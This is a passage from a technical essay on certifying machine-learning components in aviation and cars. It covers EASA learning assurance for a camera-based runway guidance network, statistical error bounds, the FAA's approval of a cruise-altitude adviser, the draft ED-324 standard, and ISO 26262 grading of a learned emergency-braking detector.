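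EASA assumes that failures of the same advisory system could be as severe as "hazardous", which would normally require level B, above the cap for machine learning. The system is therefore ineligible under EASA's assumption, although it only just qualifies under Daedalean's analysis.

The pilot's role probably explains the difference. Each rating in the advisory analysis assumes daylight and clear weather, so that the pilot can look outside, notice that the guidance is wrong and correct the approach. It is fair to expect this of a pilot who uses the display as a second opinion, but less so of one who has come to rely on it. Eighteen test approaches are weak evidence of how a pilot who relies on the display would respond.

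### What the study had to show

EASA's data objectives start with the conditions in which the network has to work. For this system, the main ones are altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance, time of day and weather, plus the brightness and contrast of the image. Annotators marked the four corners of the runway in every picture, and reviewers checked samples of their work. The developers also kept some runways out of the training data, because otherwise the network could have scored well by memorising the airports in that data.

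Balduzzi and colleagues then checked how well the data covered these conditions. They divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes and found images in about 700 of them. Most of the empty boxes represented dangerous approaches, such as those very close to the runway at a sharp angle. The data also had no desert backgrounds or runways wider than 50 metres, and too little bad weather. They concluded that the data were not complete enough.

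In their comparison with DO-178C, they list this kind of analysis as an addition to the standard's usual evidence, such as structural coverage. It reveals much more about a network than structural coverage does, but the result depends on how finely the developer divides the conditions. If a developer split each of EASA's eight parameters into ten intervals, there would be 100 million combinations, and a million images could cover at most 1% of them. The real number is smaller because some parameters depend on each other. Nobody has set a pass mark, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA does not specify which tools or methods developers should use to meet its objectives.

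The developers trained the network repeatedly on different subsets of the data to check that the result did not depend heavily on a few images. They also used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, to see whether the network relied on the runway or on something beside it.

EASA does not score the study, but the two accounts support roughly this assessment:

| Objective | What the study did | Met? |
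|---|---|---|
| Define the operating conditions (DA-03) | Listed the main parameters | Yes |
| Separate the data sets (DM-06) | Had independent groups create the training and test sets | Yes |
| Control versions of data and models (CM-01) | Tracked them from the original images to the trained model | Yes |
| Confirm that the data are suitable (DM-08) | Analysed coverage and found gaps | In part |
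| Provide generalisation bounds (LM-04) | Worked out one of two planned kinds | In part |
| Check the bounds on test data (LM-14) | Used validation data instead | In part |
| Capture full requirements (DA-02, DA-04, DA-05) | Left them mostly implicit | No |
| Verify the model on its final hardware (IMP-08 to IMP-11) | Described a plan, but flew on uncertified processors | No |

The processors were graphics chips, which raise their own certification problems. An appendix to EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) examines whether such chips could comply with aviation's hardware guidance. The partners had withheld the appendix from the first public version for confidentiality reasons.

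EASA nevertheless considers that a developer could fully cover the objectives for learning assurance and explainability, so that the system needs no extra layer of protection. That may be true of a finished product, but the prototype was not yet at that stage. It temporarily lost guidance on two approaches during the first flight. On the second flight, wrong entries in the runway database made the guidance slightly inaccurate. The monitor meant to warn the pilot did not exist yet.

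### What a generalisation bound can promise

EASA's confidence is hardest to share on LM-04, the objective to bound how much worse the network can do on new images. Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation bound.

The first kind is based on the complexity of the model and its training. It includes the textbook bound in the previous section, which guaranteed nothing even for a small network. Newer methods use the fact that many networks still work after heavy compression, which suggests that the networks are simpler than their size implies. These methods give real but weak guarantees. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound by Zhou and colleagues that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5% on ImageNet, a standard image collection, for a network that scored 65%.

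The second kind of bound relies on testing and does not depend on the network's internals. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend using this kind for the performance figures, and using complexity bounds to check whether the network has merely memorised its data. They had time only for the testing.

They first express each error as a multiple of the uncertainty that the network itself reported. If these errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ, the true average error differs from the average over *n* test images by no more than

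√2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √*n*

with probability 1 − δ. Here erf⁻¹, the inverse error function, converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve. With a cautious σ of 5, a million images and a δ of about 10⁻⁸, the margin is 0.029. For one of the six outputs the measured average was 0.284, so the true average should lie between 0.255 and 0.313. That is a tight result.

It is also partly hypothetical, because the million test images did not exist. Balduzzi and colleagues took their figures from the validation data and assumed "optimistically" that a large test set would give the same ones. An aviation project could afford to collect that test set, which would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, at six images a second, and then six weeks of work for twenty annotators.

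A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only the average error and, in an extended form, the spread. A network could satisfy it easily and still make a very large error once in a million images, and accidents come from such rare, large errors. Estimating them from the average and the spread requires assuming that errors still follow the bell curve far from its centre, where Balduzzi and colleagues found most of the departures from it.

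EASA expects to fill in the missing means of compliance partly from MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a research project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme.

### From one image to one flight hour

Aviation states its targets per flight hour, while tests of a network count errors per image. Take the earlier rate of ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and suppose that any single bad image leads to a major failure, for which the target is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The network may then fail on no more than

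10⁻⁵ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

of its images, or about one in 3.6 billion. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need around 11 billion test images without an error. At the pace above, the twenty annotators would need more than 1,200 years to label them. Assuming a bell curve doesn't solve the problem either. An error this rare lies about 6.3 standard deviations from the centre, while a million images typically reach only to about 4.9.

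Some engineers reject the idea of a failure rate for a network. *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a 2023 post on a system safety mailing list, describes the same disagreement over machine learning as over conventional software. Its author thinks EASA contradicts itself by accepting failure rates for machine learning models but not for software. A trained network can reasonably be given a failure rate for a particular mix of airports, light and weather because, although it always gives the same output for the same image, the images vary from flight to flight. The rate no longer holds when the mix changes.

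The single-image assumption is also far too strict. The system gives guidance only during the approach. If the approach takes five minutes of a one-hour flight, only 3,000 images matter and the limit rises to 3.3 × 10⁻⁹. Many errors are also harmless. Balduzzi and colleagues find that when the aircraft is lined up with the runway and within a kilometre of it, small errors in the network's six numbers barely affect the calculated distance, altitude and glide slope.

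Filtering over time helps much more. In Daedalean's design, software starts tracking a runway only after several consecutive detections and stops only after several consecutive misses. Suppose the network performs poorly and misses the runway in one image out of ten. Over five minutes, the chance of losing track is about 1.6% if the software stops after five misses in a row, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it stops after ten.

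The same reasoning applies to wrong guidance. If a dangerous output requires *k* bad images in a row, and the errors are independent, the network can have a per-image error rate *p* as long as *p*ᵏ stays below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰:

| Bad images in a row needed for a failure | Highest tolerable error rate per image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.6 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 82 |
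| 10 | 1 in 9 |

Successive camera images are nearly identical, so whatever causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the next. Balduzzi and colleagues estimated that two images must be about three seconds apart for their errors to be effectively unrelated. Ten consecutive images last one second, so they count as only one independent image. Treating them as ten would make even a mediocre network seem good enough for level C. Collecting ten independent images would take half a minute, in which a light aircraft on approach covers about a kilometre.

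Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their error figures because the network's errors there had a consistent bias, probably for lack of similar training data. Including it would have shifted the calculated glide slope. A filter can't average out such a bias, so the error would last for the entire approach. Their filter is designed for errors that average zero and are independent over time. The simulations they used to test it include the small average errors they measured, but still treat the errors in successive images as independent. They say that a complete analysis would have to deal with the correlation, but their measurements already show that the simulations overstate the filter's performance.

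A second, independent source of information is more promising. If a cross-check against satellite navigation catches all but one in a thousand dangerous errors, the camera guidance can fail once in a hundred hours and still meet the target for major failures. Even if every bad image counts as a failure, the allowed error rate per image rises to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. Demonstrating that rate would take about 11 million error-free test images, which is expensive but possible.

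The calculation again depends on the cross-check being independent of the system it checks. Daedalean's system already receives satellite positions and uses a runway database, and the database caused the inaccurate guidance on the second flight. A cross-check that looks up the runway in the same database could confirm the wrong answer. In the advisory version, the pilot provides an independent check by eye, without relying on the database, though low sun can blind both the pilot and the camera.

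### The same network with less and less pilot

The criticality and autonomy grades depend heavily on what surrounds the network. The table below keeps the network the same and changes only the pilot's role.

| Use | AI level | Worst failure | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a pilot | 1A | Major or hazardous | C or B |
| Coupled to the autopilot, with a pilot watching | 2A or higher | Up to catastrophic | Up to A |
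| No pilot | 3A or 3B | Catastrophic | A |

Connecting the system to the autopilot changes its classification on both axes. EASA expects such a system to be AI Level 2 or higher and says the developer should consider failures worse than hazardous. The AI level rises because the system now acts on its own output. The assurance level rises if the pilot has too little time to notice an error and take over.

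Removing the pilot raises the AI level again, to 3A if a remote supervisor can step in and to 3B if nobody can. If the autopilot version was already at assurance level A, the highest, that level stays the same. Balduzzi and colleagues rate undetected wrong guidance as catastrophic in this case, because it could steer a working aircraft into the ground, and they say an independent cross-check is necessary. For the same network, the tolerable error rate per image falls from 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the advisory system at level C to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the pilotless one at level A.

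The paper keeps runway detection at level D even without a pilot, which looks like a mistake. For the pilotless version, it considers only a complete loss of detection, not false detections. But its analysis of the advisory version lists locking on to the wrong runway, or on to something that isn't a runway, as one cause of wrong guidance. A pilot would catch that error by looking at the enlarged picture. Without a pilot, the detector can contribute to a catastrophe, so level D is too low. The paper includes the pilotless case only as an example, so the analysis may be unfinished.

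The assurance level can also change while the autonomy level stays the same. Suppose Daedalean offered the same advisory display for night landings, when pilots find it harder to judge their approach by eye. The system would stay at 1A because it would still only inform the pilot. But the pilot would be slower to notice wrong guidance, so the major rating would be hard to defend.

EASA's auto-taxi case, an experimental Boeing system, starts higher on the AI axis. The system listens to the controller's taxi instructions, reads them back over the radio, plans a route and, once the crew has confirmed it, steers the aircraft to the gate or runway. EASA's paper places the system at 2A because the crew can take over at any time. However, the system sends the readback without the crew's approval, which gives it some authority of its own, a feature of 2B. The paper justifies the lower level by arguing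 that a system should take the level it matches most closely, even if a few of its features belong to a higher one. This conflicts with EASA's rule that the highest function sets the level.

The auto-taxi case assigns an AI level but no severity. An aircraft on the ground, unlike one about to land, can usually stop when something goes wrong, so many of the taxi system's failures should be milder than the landing system's, even though the taxi system has more authority. But if it mishears an instruction to wait and taxis onto a runway in use, the result could be catastrophic. The crew's best chance of preventing this is to notice the error in the readback, which they don't have to approve.

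## A cruise-altitude adviser at level D, and the draft standard that stops at level C

While EASA started with general objectives, the FAA encouraged companies to put forward machine learning functions for certification, so that it could work out the necessary evidence case by case and write general rules later. A notable early case is Recommended Cruise Level (RCL), a function from the American avionics supplier Collins Aerospace that suggests cruise altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the project, and one of them works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account.

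### Why Collins started at level D

An airliner's best altitude changes during the flight as the aircraft burns fuel and meets different winds and temperatures. A conventional algorithm can calculate it, but needs a lot of computing power. Collins replaced the algorithm with a compact neural network. The pilots can ignore its suggestions, and a poor suggestion would normally just waste fuel, so the function is at DAL D.

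Collins chose such a minor function deliberately. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, as saying "We started small" during a panel at a business aviation conference. Ford said the function gave pilots no new capability and the goal was to test the certification path.

Collins also avoided the hardest technical questions by staying at level D, because DO-178C does not require structural coverage or traceable low-level requirements below level C. Cofer (2023), the Collins engineer among Bezzecchi's co-authors, had already concluded that neither kind of evidence is useful for a neural network.

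Another advantage of the function is that a conventional algorithm can compute the right answers, whereas people have to label every image for a camera-based landing system. Suppose the network takes six inputs, such as weight, temperature and wind, and a developer tests 20 values of each, which makes 64 million combinations. If the algorithm needs a tenth of a second for each one, a hundred processors can produce all the reference answers in about 18 hours.

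### What the FAA accepted

The FAA uses issue papers to settle certification questions that its existing rules leave open. Collins began the process with a white paper describing the network's design, its operational design domain, and the training data, including how Collins had collected, prepared and used them. The paper also gave test results to show that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

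Ford said that Collins worked with the FAA for over a year. They agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements, and the FAA recorded the agreement in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment, so Collins may be able to use the method in more than one product. But an issue paper settles only how to show compliance, so the equipment itself still needs approval.

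The network had to meet the same assurance level as the larger piece of software it was part of. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to the FAA's view that, until there is more experience, AI has to meet the same safety benchmarks as an equivalent conventional system. EASA's ban on lowering the level of items inside an ML constituent has much the same effect. The only level below D is E, which has no objectives, so lowering the network's level would have defeated the purpose of the trial.

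Ford holds that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. He also stressed that Collins freezes the network after training, so the same input always gives the same output. This makes tests repeatable, but it also means the network will repeat any error whenever it receives the same input.

### Starting low and moving up

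The project fits the FAA's *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance*, published in 2024. The roadmap tells developers to work within existing aviation processes and to add new methods only where the old ones clearly fall short. It limits the first approvals to "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design the system.

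In the roadmap, the assurance level determines both how much evidence a function needs and the order in which the FAA admits functions. Advisory functions at level D come first, and more critical ones follow as confidence grows. The FAA also wants to gain early experience in operations where it accepts more risk, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

This is a sensible way to learn how to certify a network, but it reveals little about how often networks fail until many flights have been checked. If RCL suggests a poor altitude, the flight burns some extra fuel and probably nobody reports it. A thousand uneventful flights would therefore be weak evidence about the network's error rate, unless Collins recorded the suggestions and later compared them with the conventional algorithm's. The FAA would learn more from its level D projects if it required such records.

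### The joint standard and its W

A case-by-case agreement is of limited use to other companies, so the roadmap also relies on industry standards. The main candidate is the draft ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, with members from industry, universities and the regulators. The committee wants regulators on both sides of the Atlantic to accept the standard as a means of compliance, as they already accept DO-178C.

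The draft standard adds a layer between the whole system and its individual software and hardware items. Like EASA's guidance, it uses a W-shaped process, with one V for developing the model and a second for implementing it in software or hardware under the existing standards.

The old and new standards meet in the middle of the W. Programmers can follow DO-178C perfectly while implementing a model and still produce something that differs from the model the developers trained. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that tests of single items cannot establish whether the implementation has preserved the model. The ML constituent may be spread over several items, such as a conventional processor and a separate accelerator chip, or may be only part of one. Developers therefore have to check its performance again in the integrated system.

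SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides that the committee presented to the FAA in August 2025, describes the objectives as "modulated", meaning that the effect of a failure on the system's safety determines which objectives apply and what evidence the developer must produce. The usual safety assessment comes first, and if it gives a level above C, the developer cannot use the standard.

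That leaves two graded levels, C and D, and the largest increase in DO-178C's requirements falls between them. The committee has to decide which checks on a network's data and training can replace the inspection of a program's internals that begins at level C. Collins's agreement with the FAA is little help, because it covers a level D project, which doesn't require that inspection.

### Why it stops at C

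Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the limit exists because the committee works by consensus and its members have not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. In the slides, the committee presents the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

The committee can use little of what DO-178C adds above level C, because the stricter coverage tests prove nothing about a neural network. The extra independent checking would carry over well, since a second team could review the data and repeat the tests, but it would be hard to justify moving from level C to level B on that basis alone.

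For ground systems, the draft admits AL 3 and SWAL 2, both of which EASA's 2024 concept paper excludes. The committee's approach is more consistent because it treats the three levels that share a column in EASA's table the same way. But unless EASA changes its limit, an air traffic control supplier could follow the whole standard at AL 3 and still have a product that EASA would not accept.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA technical report by researchers at GE companies, goes beyond the level C limit by applying a method called Overarching Properties to a level A system. The method replaces the list of objectives with three required properties: the developers have defined the right behaviour, the product behaves as defined, and anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. The third is especially demanding for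 a neural network, because nobody can point to the parts that are not needed. As research, the report does not commit the FAA to approving such a system.

### Late 2026 and still a draft

The committee has repeatedly postponed publication. In August 2025 it was aiming for June 2026. It had received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot and planned a second for March 2026, while EUROCAE ran its own public consultation. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) then gave the target as the third quarter of 2026. By October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

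The committee now expects to publish the supporting worked use cases in June 2027, instead of the second quarter of 2026. If the standard and the use cases both come out on schedule, developers will have the standard for six months before they see examples of how to apply it.

The delays matter most to EASA, which has to bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation law. EASA's November 2025 proposal already refers to the draft standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main concern was whether the standard would be ready in time for this rulemaking. EASA also insisted that the standard keep covering both aircraft and ground systems. Even if the standard is ready on time, it will not cover everything in EASA's table, because the first issue leaves out information security and human factors.

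### Process or product

The FAA has a more basic concern, which is that the standard emphasises how developers build a model over how good the finished model is. EUROCAE's own notice for the public consultation, *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), called the draft a "process standard".

In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that it expects developers to turn into requirements and then demonstrate for the deployed system. The last column gives illustrative examples, not Collins's actual requirements.

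| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for an altitude adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | The gap in feet from the reference altitude |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | Its suggestions at permitted and impermissible weights |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | The average gap to expect on future flights |
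| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | A 95% chance of being within 500 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Feet of altitude per tonne of weight |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Heavy aircraft on hot days are included |

Together, these measurements can support a stronger argument than any of them alone. Suppose a developer tests the altitude network at every tenth of a tonne of aircraft weight and finds that it always agrees with the conventional algorithm to within 100 feet. Suppose also that the developer can prove that neither output changes by more than 400 feet per tonne. Any untested weight is at most 0.05 tonnes from a tested one, and over that distance each output can move by at most 20 feet. So the two can never differ by more than

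100 + 20 + 20 = 140 feet,

at any weight in the tested range. Here precision, sensitivity and complete data give a guarantee about the product itself, however its developers built it.

The argument depends on having few inputs. Each input image to Daedalean's landing network consists of 786,432 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, the count of possible images would have more than 236,000 digits. Developers therefore have to estimate such a network's expected error from a sample, and the quality of the sample limits the quality of the estimate.

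In the August 2025 slides, the committee argues that its approach is already based on performance. System-level requirements guide the model's performance and data quality, and the committee calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It says a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also points to the safeguards around the process: the limit at level C, the ban on learning in service, and the existing system standards that stay in force. EUROCAE (2026) reports that a panel at a EUROCAE symposium in April 2026, with speakers from Airbus, Thales, Collins and EASA, agreed that the standard suits data-driven systems while keeping aviation's high level of safety. This agreement is not surprising, because the Airbus speaker co-chairs the European half of the committee.

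The reply answers part of the objection, because a standard that requires developers to set a performance threshold and test against it grades the product to some extent. But a network that gives one wrong answer in ten thousand is "correct" only if its requirements allow that error rate, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal. The FAA's list at least specifies which characteristics need a threshold.

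At levels C and D, the FAA has the better case. Learning assurance has almost no track record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method with no completed projects gives an even chance that the next product will be good enough, and one success raises that to two in three. Measurements of the actual product should therefore count for more than they do with DO-178C, which has a long record. Process still matters, because a test result means little if test images have leaked into the training data or the labels are wrong. The FAA's approach also suits grading by criticality, since a higher level could require a lower expected error or greater confidence. It would not work at levels A and B, because nobody can collect enough test data to show the required failure rates, so settling the dispute in the FAA's favour would not remove the limit at level C.

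If EASA and the FAA don't agree on what evidence to require, companies may have to certify the same product twice, with process evidence for EASA and measurements for the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US–EU agreement on accepting each other's findings. Until the regulators agree, they advise companies to build machine learning components that can meet the stricter regulator's requirements, which is reasonable for a large manufacturer but expensive for a start-up.

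### The first approvals

EASA has not waited for the standard and can handle early applications through special conditions, which are extra rules for a design feature that the normal rules do not cover. In October 2024, its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said its framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

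The first approval probably came in July 2026, about half a year late. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reports that EASA approved a system that monitors landings and warns the crew if the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. AIN mentions only "predictive algorithms", which need not involve machine learning. However, Brazil's aviation authority had already announced a special condition for AI in aircraft, including neural networks, in connection with certifying this same system (ANAC, 2025). Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had also named runway overrun warning as the likely first application in Europe.

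Neither authority seems to have announced the system's AI level or assurance level. It should be at AI Level 1, because it warns the crew and leaves the response to them. If EASA applied its usual limit, any learned part is at level C or D. Level C seems more likely, because a false warning could make a crew abandon a good landing just before touchdown.

The other candidate is Daedalean's traffic detection system, which uses cameras to find nearby aircraft that the pilot may have missed. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that the company expected approval by early 2025. In June 2025, AIN (2025) described two versions on their way to certification at DAL C with both the FAA and EASA: PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. PilotEye was still going through the process that October, according to the aircraft owners'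 and pilots' association AOPA. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* notes that Soudain later suggested a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, but there is no sign yet that either regulator has approved Daedalean's. Certifying it would be a much harder test than certifying the altitude adviser, because its network reads camera images and has to meet level C without a conventional algorithm to check its output against.

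## How ISO 26262 grades a braking function

Car makers grade their components under ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2011 and revised in 2018. The standard covers harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Like aviation's standards, it starts from hazards, but an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) depends on how often the car is in a situation where a failure would be dangerous and whether the driver could still prevent the harm, as well as on the failure's severity.

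Automatic emergency braking shows how much difference this makes. A radar and a camera monitor the road ahead, and if the car is about to hit a pedestrian, the system brakes without waiting for the driver. Suppose a neural network decides whether the object ahead is a pedestrian. It can report one who isn't there, making the car brake hard for nothing, or miss a real one, so the car doesn't brake.

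### Three ratings and a sum

Developers list the ways a function can malfunction and pair each one with the driving situations in which it could happen. They then rate each pair for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C).

| Digit | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
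| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (not used) | High probability | (not used) |

Exposure is the likelihood of the situation, not of the malfunction. For a brake failure on ice, it reflects how often people drive on ice. Controllability reflects what an average driver in a fit condition could do in time to avoid harm. It also takes into account the actions of other people, such as a pedestrian who jumps aside.

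The standard has a table that gives the ASIL for each combination. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces it to a sum:

S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

A function with a total of 6 or less, or a zero in any position, gets no ASIL. It is rated QM, for quality management, and needs only ordinary quality practice. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, 18 are QM, eight are A, six are B, three are C and one is D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives some typical ratings: an airbag that inflates for no reason is ASIL D, a failure of the brake lights is B, and a failure of the rear lights on both sides is A.

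Adding the digits makes sense because each step represents very roughly a factor of ten, so the digits work like logarithms and adding them is like multiplying probabilities. In the standard's guidance, E4 covers situations that take up more than 10% of driving time, E3 covers 1% to 10%, and E2 covers less than 1%. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, while at C3 fewer than 90% could. The scale is coarse, so a function can be graded one level higher if the situation takes up 11% of driving time rather than 9%.

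### Braking for nothing and failing to brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a hazard analysis for the learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and is meant for country roads. The team rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high and its controllability as high, because the driver can brake. It rated the severity of "ghost braking" (braking when no pedestrian is there) as high, because it can be fatal, and its controllability as very low, because the driver cannot counteract it.

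The team gave these ratings in words and published no exposure class, so converting them into an ASIL requires assumptions. Both hazards can kill, which suggests S3. Ghost braking would be C3 and a missed pedestrian C1.

| Hazard | Ratings | ASIL at E2 | ASIL at E3 | ASIL at E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost braking | S3, C3 | B | C | D |
| Missed pedestrian | S3, C1 | QM | A | B |

Ghost braking is dangerous mainly when another vehicle follows closely. On a busy road this is common enough for E4, which gives 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D. A pedestrian on a collision course is much rarer. At E2, the sum for missing the pedestrian is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is only QM. These exposure ratings are guesses, but ghost braking would still rank above a miss unless close following were much rarer than a pedestrian on a collision course. The ranking would also stay the same if "high" severity meant S2,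 which would lower each ghost-braking grade by one. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, also concluded that false alarms were the main hazard, because they could cause rear-end collisions.

The analysis grades a malfunction by the danger it adds, so a missed pedestrian gets a lower grade than an unnecessary stop. If the detector misses someone, the driver is in much the same position as in a car without emergency braking, whereas an unnecessary stop creates a danger that such a car doesn't have.

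The C1 rating is still generous because it is based on the average driver. SMIRK's detector matters only when a collision is less than four seconds away, and by then an attentive driver would often have started to brake. The misses that matter most therefore happen when the driver is inattentive, and these are usually less controllable than they would be for an average driver.

Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) got a different result for the brakes themselves in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the American road safety regulator that rated several vehicle systems, including conventional hydraulic brakes. They considered 201 driving scenarios for the brakes and gave each hazard the worst ASIL it received in any of them. Unintended braking, insufficient braking and a complete loss of braking were all rated D. Failing to brake gets a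 high grade here because a driver who notices the danger can do little about it without working brakes.

Each hazard leads to a safety goal, such as "prevent unintended braking", and the goal inherits the hazard's ASIL. Engineers then derive detailed requirements from the goal, and these inherit the ASIL too. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) derived eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements for the brakes in a separate report, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*.

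A single pedestrian detector can therefore have an ASIL D requirement not to raise false alarms and a QM or ASIL A requirement not to miss anyone. The same weights produce both kinds of error, so developers can't build half the network to each grade. Either the whole network has to meet the higher grade, or another part of the system has to prevent ghost braking, for instance by limiting how hard and how long the car can brake. The standard also has rules for splitting an ASIL between independent components.

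The two grades also affect how developers tune the detector. A network typically gives each detection a confidence score, and the system acts on scores above a threshold. The grades favour a higher threshold, which causes fewer false alarms but more misses. SMIRK's requirements similarly allow the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but limit false positives to 0.1% per image within 80 metres. The two rates measure different things, and the team adapted them from earlier research instead of deriving them from an ASIL, but they fit the view that the driver will deal with most misses.

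### Taking the driver away

That view fails if nobody is watching the road. ISO 26262 has no scale for autonomy, but *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) points out that controllability depends on the type and level of driving automation. Without an attentive driver, the controllability rating for a missed pedestrian changes from C1 to C3. Its row in the table above then matches the row for ghost braking, and at E2 its grade rises from QM to B.

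The exposure rating may also rise. A human driver slows down for most pedestrians long before emergency braking is needed. If a driverless car has no other way to detect pedestrians, everyone who steps into the road depends on the detector. The high threshold that suited the driver-assistance system could then be dangerous.

Brewer and colleagues show the effect of automation on a lane-centring system, which steers to keep the car in its lane. They use SAE International's levels of driving automation. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no driver in certain conditions, and at Level 5 it needs no driver in any conditions.

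| Lane-centring hazard | Level 1, or Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, or Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steers too little and leaves the lane | B | D |
| Steers too much and leaves the lane | D | D |
| Stops working without warning | B | D |
| Hands over control badly | B | D, if a person can take over |
| Interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D |

Under the sum rule, a hazard at S3 and E4 rises from ASIL B to ASIL D when controllability goes from C1 to C3.

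At Level 2, the grade depends on whether the driver is assumed to be engaged. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which people took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 42 metres in 1.5 seconds. Other studies suggest that a driver may need around ten seconds to refocus on the road, during which a car at the same speed would travel nearly 280 metres. Brewer and colleagues therefore treat disengagement as foreseeable misuse and rate it separately. A manufacturer that assumes an engaged driver will get a much lower grade for the same system, so an assessor should ask for evidence that drivers stay engaged.

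EASA's scheme, by contrast, gives autonomy its own axis, so more autonomy can add objectives even when the possible harm stays the same.

In ISO 26262, more autonomy doesn't raise a hazard's grade once controllability reaches C3. Excessive steering already gets the highest grade, D, with an engaged driver, so removing the driver can't raise it. The lane-centring grades are also the same at Levels 3, 4 and 5, although at Level 3 a person who can take over after a warning provides some protection. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability at Levels 4 and 5. They assumed C3 because some proposed vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals.

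Low exposure can also keep the grade low when a failure is severe. At E1 the highest possible sum is 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, so even a fatal failure that nobody can control gets only ASIL A. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) describes this problem for emergency manoeuvres in automated cars. Some hazards were graded A or QM because the situations were so rare, even though the function exists to handle such situations. The paper concluded that the ASIL could not determine the safety goals. A learned emergency brake has the same problem, because its failures to brake get the lowest grade in situations where it is rarely needed.

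### What a higher ASIL demands

The ASIL mainly changes the development work. According to *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), it determines which methods the standard recommends or requires for systems, hardware and software. These include safety analyses that work forwards from possible causes and others that work backwards from harmful effects.

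Part 6 of the standard covers software and lists its methods in tables. For each ASIL, a method has one of three marks: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended, and "o" for no recommendation either way. Developers who leave out a highly recommended method need to justify what they did instead. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce the table for handling errors in the software architecture:

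| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

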